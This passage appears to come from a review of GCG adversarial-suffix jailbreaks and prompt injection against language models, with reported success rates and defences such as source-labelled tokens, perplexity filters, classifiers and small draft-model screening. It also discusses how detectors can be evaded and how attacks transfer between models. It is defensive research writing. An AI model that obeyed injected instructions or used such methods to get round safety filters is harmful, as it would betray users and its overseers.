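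A model's resistance also depends on what the attacker wants it to do. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred suffixes, reports that GCG run directly on Llama-3-8B got past its refusals 5 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Mistral. It attributes Llama's resistance to Meta's preference training. But in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), GCG made the same Llama model follow injected instructions 50.7 per cent of the time. Training a model to refuse harmful requests probably does little against injections, which can ask for something as ordinary as sending an email.

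*Origin Is All You Need* proposes a defence that labels every token with its source, so that the model gives less weight to instructions from an untrusted page. The attacker can choose the words but not the labels. With this defence, GCG's success rate fell from 50.7 to 1.4 per cent. This is a harder test than a transfer attack, because the attacker could search on the defended model itself. But both attacks in the test came from earlier work, and an attack designed around the labels might do better. Tsinghua's 2017 denoiser also seemed strong until attackers took it into account.

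*Snare* describes another defence, which fine-tunes a model to mislead attackers who search for suffixes. Suffixes hardly transferred between the original and defended models in either direction, although the two differ only by a small set of added weights. Nearly identical models therefore may not share jailbreaks if one has been trained against the attack.

Another safeguard is a filter outside the model that rejects text too improbable to be ordinary writing. It can catch suffixes because they are visible in the prompt. In Zhang and Wei's tests on Vicuna, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 72.7 to 28.0 per cent. It cut the success rate of the momentum version only from 86.1 to 76.0 per cent, apparently because momentum happened to produce more probable text.

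Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check requests and answers. They argue that safeguards trained into a model's weights will stay vulnerable to attackers who train a surrogate on the model's harmless answers. Zou and colleagues were less hopeful about detectors, noting that those for adversarial images had all failed because an attacker can fool the detector and the model together. Keeping the detector secret makes this harder, but attacks can still transfer to it.

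*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models (2026)* uses transfer for defence. It describes a safeguard that runs each prompt on small models first, on the assumption that a jailbreak built for a large model will work on them too. In its example, a jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. This is weak evidence that the two models share a flaw, because OPT-125m has no training to refuse. The defence does not require a shared flaw, since an unsafe answer from the small model is enough to flag the prompt before the large model replies.
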